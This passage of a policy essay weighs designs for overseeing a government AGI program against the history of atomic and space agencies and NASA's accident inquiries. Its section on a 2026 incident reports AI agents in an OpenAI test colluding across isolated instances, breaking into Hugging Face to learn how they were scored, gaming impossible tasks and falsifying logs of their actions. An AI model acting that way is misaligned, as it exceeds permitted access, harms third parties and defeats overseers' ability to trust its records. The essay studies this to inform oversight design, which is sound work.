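| Budget | Perhaps fees that the law requires AI companies to pay | Makes it harder to starve the regulator of money, but may tie it to the industry |
| Reporting duties | A report on dangers within 90 days, possibly with a secret and a public version | Puts warnings on record before anyone can dismiss their authors |
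| Expertise | No required qualifications | Congress could demand technical experience, which would make purely political appointments harder |
| Staggered terms | Not mentioned | Spreads appointments over several years, but the president can now end a term early |

Staggered terms have lost the most force. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains that the FTC's members served seven-year terms ending in different years, and that the law limited how many could come from one party. A new president therefore inherited earlier presidents' appointees. Without removal protection, the president can dismiss them in the first week.

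Reporting duties have survived best because they do not depend on the regulator keeping its members. A law could require the inspectors to send each serious finding to Congress and the president at the same time, without White House edits. Dismissing an inspector afterwards would not withdraw the report, and Congress would see the dismissal as a sign that something was wrong. Sunstein's 90-day report would be a useful start, but a single report cannot cover models built after it.

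Sunstein designed his commission for private companies, and parts of it would not work on a government program. Fines would only move public money from one agency to another, and there might be no company to pay the fees. He also suggested that the commission might have to consult the secretary of defense in some cases. If the Pentagon ran the AI program, that would give the builder a say in its own regulation. Congress would have to name the government's laboratories in the law, fund the inspectors separately and give them the right to enter secret sites, which the 1974 Act did not do for most of the atomic weapons complex.

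## The case for an open civilian agency on the model of NASA

Supporters of an open agency want a civilian program modeled on NASA, and in particular on the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. The agency would publish most of its results and spread the work across many universities and companies, so that outside scientists, journalists and legislators could notice a problem without first getting a security clearance. It would keep secrecy to a minimum, and a regulator would need a legal right to enter secret laboratories only if any existed.

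### The Apollo proposal

Chessen and Martell made their argument in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, five months after the call for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the first chief digital and AI officer of the Department of Defense, so they are not likely opponents of military AI. They estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, equal to $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project spent the money in secret on a single weapon, while Apollo's public spending went to technologies such as guidance and propulsion that had both civilian and military uses. Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be useful in so many fields that the United States will need to apply it widely as well as invent it.

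Trust is central to their case. By their count, nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet it lost public support because people connected it with bombs and feared invisible radiation. The US atomic commission probably also reduced that support by withholding its worst accident study, which helps their argument for openness.

Their program would fund technical approaches that private labs neglect, pay for safety research and set up local offices to help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices help farmers. *Charting a New Course* (Leader, 2023) had already proposed a national AGI agency that would combine the Manhattan Project's central command, Apollo's public engagement and the loose network of institutions behind ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

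Chessen and Martell want rigorous testing but do not name anyone who would check the program's tests or could stop its work. They seem to expect openness to provide much of that oversight. They also hope that a peaceful, scientific program would avoid a militarised race with China. Apollo was peaceful, but it was still a race. President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing before 1970, and in a recorded meeting in 1962 he told NASA's administrator that he was not that interested in space and wanted to beat the Soviet Union.

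### What the 1958 Act set up

The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 required NASA to let the public inspect its information unless another law required the agency to withhold it or the government had classified it for national security. By contrast, Congress had made Restricted Data secret by default.

The Act also gave the administrator no authority to withhold information, even classified information, from the proper committees of Congress. But those committees had to ask for it, whereas the Joint Committee was entitled to be told without asking. The 1958 Act also uses the phrase "fully and currently informed," but for the duty that NASA and the Department of Defense had to each other.

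To manage the split between civilian and military space work, the Act created a liaison committee with equal numbers from NASA and the armed forces. If either side thought the other was harming its work, its head could appeal to the president, whose decision was final. The atomic law of 1946 had given only the military this right of appeal. The division was workable because officials could usually tell a weather satellite from a missile, even when both used similar rockets. A similar division would be much harder to draw for an AI model that can do both civilian and military work.

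Congress gave NASA a single administrator, a civilian nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with "authority and control over all personnel and activities". One person can decide faster than five commissioners, but an engineer who fails to convince the administrator has no one else of equal rank to appeal to.

The National Aeronautics and Space Council sat above NASA. The president chaired it, and its members included the secretaries of state and defense, NASA's administrator, the chairman of the US atomic commission and up to three eminent private citizens. It advised the president on the whole national program and on which agency should do what. NASA's head was one of up to nine members, whereas the head of India's space agency chairs the commission above it. The council coordinated the agencies' work but did not inspect it. Kennedy handed the chair to his vice president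 in 1961, and Nixon abolished the council in 1973.

The Act mentions safety once, in a list of qualities to improve in aircraft and spacecraft, along with speed and efficiency. It required NASA's contractors to report every invention promptly and in writing, but did not similarly require them to report dangers.

### Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia

NASA has lost three crews in its spacecraft. After each loss, it waited well over a year before flying people in that type of craft.

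| Accident | Deaths | Main investigation | Report | Next crew in that type of craft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1, 27 January 1967 | 3 | Board appointed by NASA, mostly of its own staff | April 1967 | October 1968 |
| Challenger, 28 January 1986 | 7 | Commission appointed by the president | June 1986 | September 1988 |
| Columbia, 1 February 2003 | 7 | Board appointed by NASA, with an outside chairman | August 2003 | July 2005 |

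Apollo 1 never flew because a fire broke out in its cabin during a launch rehearsal. The cabin was full of pure oxygen and flammable material, and the pressure inside held the inward-opening hatch shut. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. A few months earlier, a manager at General Electric had warned the head of the Apollo spacecraft office about fire in pure oxygen. The office head thought there was enough margin to keep a fire from starting, but conceded that they would have problems if one did.

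NASA's administrator, James Webb, persuaded President Johnson to let the agency investigate the Apollo 1 fire itself. NASA's review board never identified the exact source of ignition, but it published about 3,000 pages and bluntly criticized poor design and workmanship. NASA then fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and stopped using pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad.

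The inquiry did not reveal everything. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo, had sent the spacecraft's builder, North American Aviation, a scathing review of its delays and quality control. Congress learned of the review only when Senator Walter Mondale asked about it at a hearing after the fire, and Webb appeared not to know of it. The Senate's space committee later said NASA should have told it about the problems. This was the gap in the 1958 Act, because the committee could not request a review its members did not know existed.

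The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in these joints as early as 1981. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that a failure could kill the crew. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying because cold stiffens the seals and makes them less effective. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's management withdrew it. The senior officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

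President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. At one of its televised hearings, the physicist Richard Feynman dipped a piece of the rubber in iced water and showed that it lost its spring. Feynman also found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. NASA redesigned the joint, created a safety office at headquarters and largely stopped launching commercial satellites on the shuttle.

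The Rogers commission on the Challenger accident stressed poor communication. A House committee reviewed the evidence and concluded that the deeper problem was years of bad technical judgement by people who had known about the problem with the seals. It also admitted that Congress had helped create the pressure to fly more often. NASA had been planning for 24 flights a year, although it had never managed more than nine. The second inquiry is good evidence for openness, because a closed investigation would probably have produced one explanation and left nobody in a position to dispute it.

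The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, 16 days after a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing during launch. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. They asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without disaster, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Managers were also working to launch a section of the International Space Station in February 2004, and NASA had distributed a screensaver that counted down to the launch date.

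Members of Congress objected that NASA had appointed the board investigating the loss of Columbia and written its terms. NASA rewrote the terms, and the chairman, the retired admiral Harold Gehman, added members and hired independent staff. His board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam and found clear similarities to the Challenger accident. The Challenger report had been published 17 years earlier, and many people at NASA had read it.

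### The safety panel and the technical authority

After the Apollo 1 fire, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a small group of mostly outside experts who review NASA's safety plans and advise the administrator on hazards. The panel cannot delay a launch, although NASASpaceflight (2026) calls it "powerful".

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's record before the Columbia accident shows both its value and its weakness. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as chairman, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. He was concerned about postponed repairs and upgrades rather than the foam that later struck Columbia, and he did not expect trouble on the next few flights. NASA had replaced five of the panel's nine members in 2001. Some of those removed thought NASA was punishing them for their criticism, while NASA said it wanted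 younger members with newer skills. The Columbia board found that the panel had little influence, and all its members resigned in September 2003. Congress later required the panel to report every year to Congress as well as to NASA's administrator.

The Columbia board also asked for a stronger safeguard, an independent technical authority inside NASA that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board took the idea partly from the Navy's reactor program, which Admiral Rickover had built. The admiral's political influence had alarmed Senator Symington, but Rickover's engineers could refuse a shortcut without approval from the people who wanted the submarine.

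NASA adopted a looser version, which had its most public test in June 2006. The chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery until NASA had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that a crew in a damaged shuttle could wait at the space station for rescue, and both officials accepted his decision for that reason. The flight went well. The new arrangement had brought the objection to the top of the agency and into the newspapers, which Thiokol's engineers had not managed to do, but the final decision was still made by the person responsible for the schedule.

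### What the Starliner investigation adds

NASA's most recent major investigation concerns Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. In June 2024 its thrusters failed as it approached the station with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard, and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement. The crew and ground controllers regained control and docked. NASA later judged the capsule unsafe to carry them home and brought it back empty, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). The two astronauts, who had planned to stay a week or two, returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

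NASA had hired two companies, Boeing and SpaceX, so that it would always have a spare spacecraft. In February 2026 NASA said that it had let this goal influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during Boeing's mission and just after it. Jared Isaacman, its administrator, said that advocacy for the program had "exceeded reasonable bounds". But hiring two companies also helped NASA a great deal, because without SpaceX's capsule it would have found it much harder to refuse to bring the astronauts home in Boeing's.

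The investigation also showed that NASA was slow to classify the mishap. NASA calls an event a Type A mishap, its most serious category, if the damage reaches $2 million or a craft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight. Isaacman put the Starliner losses at about a hundred times the $2 million threshold, yet NASA did not apply the label until 20 months after the launch. ClickOrlando (2026) reports that he blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on track. Any reporting rule in a state AI program would have the same weakness if the managers who want the next training run also decide what counts as an incident.

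Boeing worked under a fixed-price contract with what Isaacman called "limited-touch" supervision, and he said this left NASA knowing too little about the spacecraft to certify it confidently. A government that steers private AI labs by contract could easily end up in the same position, with the power to approve models it does not understand.

Isaacman took office in December 2025, a month after the investigators had finished, so he was criticising other people's decisions, which is easier than criticising one's own. India's inquiry into the Devas contract likewise began only under a new chairman. Still, NASA published 311 pages about its own failures even though nobody had died, and before engineers had fully established why the thrusters failed.

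In all these cases, publicity helped once something had visibly gone wrong. It made officials explain themselves and gave engineers the money and time for repairs. It helped much less beforehand, when the evidence was a worn seal or a worrying memo that few outsiders knew about or could interpret. Publicity can even add to the pressure to go ahead, because missing a deadline that a president has announced on television is embarrassing. An open program would still need someone inside it who can refuse permission to proceed.

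### India's unpublished launch report

India's space agency, ISRO, is a recent comparison. Its main rocket, the PSLV, failed on 18 May 2025 while carrying a radar satellite. ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, said that pressure had dropped in the third stage and that a national committee was investigating (Gupta, 2025, *What led to the failure of PSLV-C61 mission?*). On 12 January 2026 the next PSLV also failed in its third stage, and ISRO lost the 16 satellites it carried.

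The committee's findings on the first failure never became public, according to NDTV's *PSLV Launch Fail Not Sabotage, Internal Probe On, Says Minister Jitendra Singh* (2026). EurAsian Times (2026) reports that the committee sent its report to the Prime Minister's Office, which decided against publishing it for reasons that remain unclear. One possible explanation is that the second rocket carried a surveillance satellite from India's defence research organisation (Bharadwaj, *The PSLV Setback*, 2026), and a government may be reluctant to publicise faults in a rocket it uses for such work.

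ISRO does publish its findings on some failures. *GSLV-F10/EOS-03 Mission Failure* gives its committee's conclusions about the 2021 failure of another rocket, the GSLV. On 25 February 2026 ISRO explained why a navigation satellite had never reached its proper orbit. Its *NVS-02 Spacecraft* (2026) identifies the most likely cause as a loose connector that kept a signal from reaching a valve. In an update on the PSLV that same day, ISRO said only that an expert committee was reviewing the problem. Whether India publishes such findings seems to depend on what the government prefers in each case.

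The science minister, Jitendra Singh, told reporters in February 2026 that the two failures had different causes. He ruled out sabotage as far as he could see and promised a committee of experts from outside ISRO. ISRO also seems to have taken the first report seriously. Bharadwaj writes that the second launch followed that report's recommendations and went through seven readiness reviews, the most for any PSLV. Unnamed sources in Rediff's *The Puzzling Failure of PSLV-C62* (2026) said that ISRO had replaced the third stage's graphite nozzle with one made of a tougher composite, as the report advised.

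Publishing the report might therefore not have saved the second rocket. NASA published everything about Challenger's seals and then lost Columbia to a foam strike. But without the report, outside engineers could not judge how well the new nozzle addressed the first failure, and they still cannot check the minister's statement that the failures were unrelated. The Space Review wrote that there was little clarity about what ISRO had learned or fixed before it flew again. The second rocket also carried 15 smaller satellites for Indian and foreign customers. None of the Indian companies had insured theirs, because no affordable cover was available, so they bore the loss themselves.

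The minister had hoped for a launch as early as June 2026, but the repair has taken longer. On 12 November, ISRO test-fired a new version of the third stage with stronger seals and another change to the nozzle, but it did not give the cause of either failure in its announcement, according to Jspace News' *ISRO completes static test of strengthened PSLV third stage* (2026). ISRO now aims to launch in early 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Hindustan Times' *India eyes early-2027 launch of PSLV workhorse rocket after two failures* (2026).

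### What an AI program could keep if it had to be secret

Even advocates of an Apollo program for AI accept some secrecy. Chessen and Martell call expensive models "critical national assets, requiring protection from theft and manipulation". Anyone who copies a finished model has the whole product, whereas photographs of a Moon rocket still left a spy with a rocket to build.

NASA has some experience of working this way, because the shuttle also flew secret military missions. During one in December 1988, booster debris damaged more than 700 of Atlantis's heat-shield tiles. The crew saw the damage through a camera on the robot arm, but secrecy rules made them encrypt the pictures, which arrived in such poor quality that engineers on the ground thought the damage was minor. The crew survived, partly by luck, but secrecy had hindered the damage assessment even though everyone involved in it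 had clearances.

Secrecy would weaken the technical authority least, because it never depended on publicity. An AI program could give one office control over safety requirements, such as the tests a model must pass before it gets access to the internet, and forbid program managers to waive them. The office would need its own budget and enough computing power to repeat the tests. To improve on NASA's version, Congress could require the program's head to send Congress a written explanation within days of overruling the office.

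A safety panel could also work in secret if its members had clearances and could visit any laboratory. It should report directly to Congress, and preferably someone other than the program's head should choose its members. Congress could keep the 1958 rule that classification is no reason to refuse a committee information, and add the Joint Committee's right to be told of problems without having to ask.

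Accident reports are harder to publish, but it can be done. NASA cut proprietary and private material from the Starliner report, but readers can learn from it what the agency's managers did wrong. An AI program could publish who knew about a failed test, who approved the next step and what changed afterwards, while withholding the model's design and training method. The program should not decide alone what to cut, because it will often be hard to tell embarrassing material from sensitive material. The safety panel could review the cuts.

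Outside scrutiny would shrink the most. During the Challenger investigation, Feynman could test a piece of rubber in front of the cameras, but an outside scientist cannot test a model that the government will not release. Accidents would also be easier to hide. NASA could not have concealed the loss of Challenger because millions of people watched it break apart, whereas perhaps a dozen people would know if a secret model copied itself out of its test environment. The program would need a written list of events that automatically start an investigation and halt further training, and somebody other than its managers would have to decide whether one had occurred.

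## The case against copying these institutions for AI

Supporters of the designs described so far disagree about who should run a state AI program, but most assume that a government should have one and that atomic and space history can guide it. Their opponents reject one or both assumptions. Some think that nobody should be racing to build AGI and that a state program would speed up the race. Others might accept AGI but don't want a single government to control it. Still others think comparisons with nuclear technology mislead policymakers, regardless of who builds AGI.

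### A race that nobody should run

Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), his reply to that year's proposal for a Manhattan-style program, he called an AGI race "a suicide race". He reasoned that a system better than people at all mental work would also be better at AI research, so it could quickly improve and copy itself. Nobody knows how to control such a system or how to match its goals to ours. A race leaves no time to find out and favors whoever hands the most decisions to the AI, so the winning country would lose control of what it had built. Tegmark wanted the United States to develop "Tool AI" instead, to strengthen industry, science, health care and defense without creating AGI.

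Tegmark is probably too certain that control is impossible. As evidence he cited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who joined a public warning in 2023 that AGI could cause human extinction. They have kept trying to build AGI, so they presumably think they can manage the danger. But Tegmark's argument doesn't require certainty, because even a modest chance of an irreversible disaster would be a strong reason not to hurry.

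It is less clear that a state program would make the race faster. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighed the effects of merging Western projects. Pooling computing power would speed up American work, and a longer lead might let the United States slow down later, when the systems became most dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, and a merged project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

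The Manhattan Project continued after the threat of a German bomb had largely subsided, as an opinion article in Common Dreams points out. A state AGI program may also be unable to gain a long lead over its rivals. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarizes a study by Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that rivals would stay close behind even if an AI program had the security of Los Alamos. The leader would then have little time for safety work.

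However, private companies would keep racing if the government stayed out. Tegmark's argument is against building AGI at all, and only governments could enforce a ban. One proposal from Forethought would use state power to halt development without creating a state program. Once AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and convene other nations to draft treaties. A month is very short for treaty-making, but the proposal sets the stopping point in advance.

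### One project and too much power

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that an American state project would give no ownership or influence to the about 95.8 percent of the world's population who live outside the United States. Even Americans might not control it, as Harry Truman did not learn of the Manhattan Project until he became president. AGI could also automate policing, propaganda and military work, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

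Merging all the Western labs would also create a safety risk, according to Forethought's 2024 analysis, because fewer outsiders would have both the technical skill and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Someone inside could then more easily train a model to secretly serve one person or group (a "secret loyalty"). A government could write checks and balances into the project, but it could also remove them later, whereas rival companies limit each other's power without anyone having to enforce a rule. Mainly for this reason, Forethought judged that a merger would probably be harmful on balance, but it stressed that it was very unsure.

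Bostrom would have one or more companies build AGI and offer shares to investors around the world, including the governments of U.S. rivals. The U.S. government would regulate the companies and could stop them from training or selling a dangerous model, but it would promise not to nationalize them. He argues that foreign investors would have less reason to race against a company they partly owned, and that company and government would each limit the other's power.

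Bostrom supports the claim that this is fairer with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same share, to 1, when one person has everything. If 4.2 percent of people share something equally and everyone else has nothing, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's ownership of stocks. The difference is small, and it could reverse if the coefficient measured control instead of ownership. Control could be far more concentrated, because some shares in his imaginary company carry 1,000 votes each, and he suggests that founders might receive them.

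His plan also has gaps in safety accountability. He lists disclosure requirements and whistleblower rules among the drawbacks of selling shares in the United States, and suggests listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda as one way to reduce regulation and disclosure. That would help the company, but the public would know less about any danger. He also suggests giving several countries keys that together could shut down the data centers, but their purpose is to deter the American government from seizing the company. A key holder that had invested in the company might never use its key in response to a failed safety test if profits were at stake.

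A third possibility is international ownership. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its proposal on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built a global satellite communications network and gave members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting its basic goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Leaders of all nine countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers.

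Shared switches would provide stronger stop authority than any of the atomic or space commissions had, because the prime ministers of Canada and Japan do not answer to the American president. But the list of major decisions does not include starting a training run, so the United States might be able to start one over the other countries' objections. The table compares the main options, drawing on Bostrom and Forethought.

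| Model | Owner | Who could halt it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| American state program | US government | The president | Puts the most power in one place |
| Regulated private labs | Private investors | The government, within the law | Labs race each other |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | The US government; perhaps a group of foreign ones | Founders and rich investors could dominate |
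| Intelsat-style project | Founding governments and other investors | The founding governments | More bureaucracy, and secrets are harder to keep |
| UN-led project | Governments worldwide | Member states, if they could agree | Deadlock, and concessions to authoritarian states |

Forethought's publications take different positions. The 2026 note tentatively prefers an international project to both a national one and regulated companies, and *AGI and World Government* argues that the possibility of AGI leading to a world government strengthens the case for having a coalition of democratic governments run the first project. So the institute worries less about government ownership than about one government with nobody to restrain it.

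Private companies can also concentrate power dangerously. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. He wants public ownership for much the same reason Bostrom fears it. A president at least faces voters and courts, but one who also controlled the most capable AI would be much harder to restrain than the head of one company among several.

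### How the nuclear comparison misleads

Rebecca Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over dozens of other analogies and now distorts policy. Her September 2026 article, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points to officials such as Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She accepts that the comparison draws attention to the danger of one person holding too much responsibility, since the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model, just as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. But governments never released nuclear weapons for the public to use and improve. A bomb also kills at once, while a released model may do damage later, when many people use it for attacks or fraud.

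The emphasis on weapons also leaves out most uses of AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes AI as a general-purpose technology that companies and governments will use mainly for ordinary work. The paper also argues that even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the military value of AI rises gradually with its performance. It allows that superintelligence might be an exception by giving its creator a lasting advantage. This exception matters because the people who want a state program are mostly thinking of AI at that level.

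Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He found that the nuclear model could be useful if AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical equipment that can be monitored. If dangerous AI becomes cheap, he thinks the voluntary rules scientists made for genetic engineering may be a better guide. He also warned against relying on software controls, because the United States had failed to stop encryption programs from spreading.

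Whether a lesson applies to AI therefore depends on which features of the technology it relies on. The table lists the main differences noted by Hatz, Vermeer, and Horowitz and Kahn, and adds space technology for comparison.

| | Atomic energy | Space | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | At first, governments and their contractors | At first, governments and their contractors | Mostly private companies |
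| Making another copy | Takes a plant and fissile material | Takes another rocket | Takes a copied file and computers to run it |
| Scarce input that inspectors can count | Uranium and plutonium | Nothing comparable | Advanced chips, but with gaps |
| Civilian and military uses | Share fuel and reactors | Share rockets, but differ in the cargo | One model can serve both |
| Measures of safety | Radiation doses; accident odds long disputed | Safe flights; odds of failure disputed | No agreed measure |
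| Can act on its own | No | Only as programmed | Yes |
| Time to develop a new design | Often 10 to 20 years | Often many years | Often months |
| Agreement about the danger | Broad after Hiroshima | Broad, especially after accidents | Much weaker |

### What the differences change

In 1946 the US government already paid most of the Americans who knew how to build a bomb. In AI, the main actors are outside government, and Poneman thinks it is too late for governments to monopolize the technology (*Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, 2024). This weakens Nehru's case for gathering the specialists in one place, because a state AI program would have to outbid the labs or absorb them, and absorbing them would remove the program's outside critics. With so many specialists outside government, it is also more important that overseers have their own experts, which is the lesson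 of NASA's trouble with Starliner.

The ease of copying AI models weakens a regulator's power to stop work more than its other powers. Moving a reactor, its fuel or a set of centrifuges across a border is fairly likely to attract attention. But once a developer openly releases an AI model, very little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply retrain it to remove its safeguards, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) explains. Shutting down a reactor makes it safer, but shutting down an AI lab does nothing about the copies that thieves or customers already have. The power to stop work after a problem appears is therefore much less useful for AI, while the nuclear practice of requiring permission before a plant starts is more useful. An AI regulator would have to require permission before release and, because of theft, before the program trained a dangerous model.

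Nuclear inspectors can check a country's account of its activities by measuring uranium and plutonium. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no equivalent. Chips are the closest, since a few companies dominate their production. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers to China, and better algorithms can achieve more with fewer chips. These problems are serious for an international ban but matter much less for supervising one state program, because its regulator would not have to find every chip in the world. It could put meters in the program's data centers and compare the computing power used with the training runs the program reported. Hidden data centers would still be a danger, as hidden enrichment plants are for nuclear inspectors.

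The division of work between NASA and the Pentagon is probably the hardest arrangement to copy. Bostrom notes that a capable model could plan military operations, run drones and carry out cyberattacks even if nobody had designed it for war. An agency could call itself civilian and still build what amounts to a weapon. *Dual Use Deception*, an article on arms control, explains that when outsiders cannot easily tell military uses from civilian ones, they need closer monitoring to detect a violation. An AI program would therefore need inspectors who could see what the model was doing, whatever the agency called itself. The British argument for having a minister with no stake in either use settle disputes over fissile material still makes sense, because military and civilian users would compete for the same models and computers.

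AI also lacks an agreed test of safety. Engineers can measure a worker's radiation dose or see whether a satellite has reached orbit, but a model that passes a thousand tests may behave differently in the next situation. A rule that allowed training whenever a score fell below some limit could give false confidence. But nuclear regulators were less certain than this contrast suggests, as the US atomic commission's widely differing accident estimates showed. Hostile public questioning, like that at the commission's hearings on emergency cooling, would be at least as useful for AI, where the assumptions are newer and the numbers less reliable.

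AI's military value grows gradually, which creates another problem. The first atomic test gave politicians a fairly obvious point at which to decide, even if France's leaders let officials do most of the work beforehand. An AI program might never reach such a point, because each model would be only somewhat better than the last. A legislature would have to set decision points in advance, based on computing power or on what a model can do.

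### The break-in at Hugging Face

The greatest difference is that an AI system can act on its own. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit weaknesses in software. Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's agreement.

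METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of an error, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test scored them. They recognized that this was outside their assignment but went ahead. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and one agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others.

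The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions and sometimes succeeded on a small scale. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that they mostly wanted to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. That is a little reassuring, but people also rely on these records when they investigate.

The atomic and space agencies assumed that danger came from equipment and the people who ran it, so an honest engineer with a gauge could find out the truth. An AI program cannot assume this, because a model, unlike a reactor, could tamper with measurements to get a better safety rating. Inspectors would need records that the models cannot alter and tests that the models do not recognize or control. Physical security would also protect less, since the agents reached another company's systems without anyone carrying anything out of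 the building. A halt would have to take effect in minutes or hours, not the seven months India took to halt the Devas contract.

However, OpenAI had some control over the investigation, a weakness familiar from NASA's accident boards. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove nonpublic information from their report, although METR wrote that the report noted any important removals. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the company's plans to prevent another. Greenblatt wrote that agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, but the investigation did not cover this either.

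METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the work. It admitted that the researchers had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. This admission makes the findings more credible, but it also shows the limits of an inspection that depends on an invitation. METR had to work within its agreement with OpenAI, whereas Congress had pressed NASA into rewriting the terms of the Columbia inquiry. METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations of such incidents, with deep access and perhaps months to work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

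In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The incident strengthens Tegmark's case, because the agents pursued goals that nobody had given them and cooperated in ways that nobody had planned. But the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, so it does not prove that people cannot control such systems. It also does not show that a state program would do worse, because a private company, OpenAI, ran the test. However, OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in secret, because the victim was another company with its own reasons to speak. A state program could hide an attack much more easily if its agents attacked only other government computers.

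### Do the lessons depend on uranium?

Defenders of the historical comparison reply that its best lessons are about organizations. The misleading papers on the Devas satellites, the withheld accident study and the overruling of safety officials at NASA were problems of information, incentives and authority. Much the same problems could occur at an agency that trains AI models.

Hatz makes a scholarly version of this argument in a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She found that many of them do not depend on the two technologies being very similar. Some borrow ideas for describing rivalry, some learn from failures, and some use the bold proposals of the 1940s to widen today's options. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The studies of domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic. They recommend, for instance, that developers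 prove their risks are below a set limit and decide beforehand which incidents they must report.

The reply works well against Horowitz and Kahn, who mainly attack plans for international control of AI. They recommend learning from bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, although a language model is no more like a pill or an airliner than a reactor. So they also believe that people can learn from an institution whose product is very different from AI.

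Oversight of atomic and space commissions depended partly on what they built. Rockets and reactors gave outsiders some physical evidence even when officials told them nothing. AI would give them much less, so copying the same reporting lines would produce weaker oversight. A state AGI program would need additional safeguards made for AI, such as those that *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers. It would also need much faster oversight, since auditors and accident boards often took months or years.

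There have also been only a few atomic and space programs, and nobody can rerun them with a different design. Vermeer quotes a warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". A lesson that appears in several countries and in both fields deserves more trust than one that rests on a single admired leader or lucky flight. The danger of letting a program control what its overseers read is one lesson that recurs in this way.

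The reply does little to settle who should own AGI, but it is a reason not to rely on private ownership alone. Morton Thiokol and Boeing were private companies with many shareholders, and both had trouble getting bad news to the people who needed it. Bostrom's company would need independent inspectors as much as a commission would. Better supervision also cannot fully answer Tegmark, because a program could report every danger promptly, admit honest inspectors and still be racing to build something nobody can control.

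## Whether secrecy protects safety or hides failures

The competing views of a state AI program differ first on secrecy. Admirers of India's commissions and of the Joint Committee accept a secret program as long as the right few people know what it is doing. Supporters of an Apollo-style agency think secrecy would make the program more dangerous. Both sides can cite the atomic record, because spies stole a bomb design and officials used secrecy to hide harm to their own citizens.

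### How information can be secret from birth

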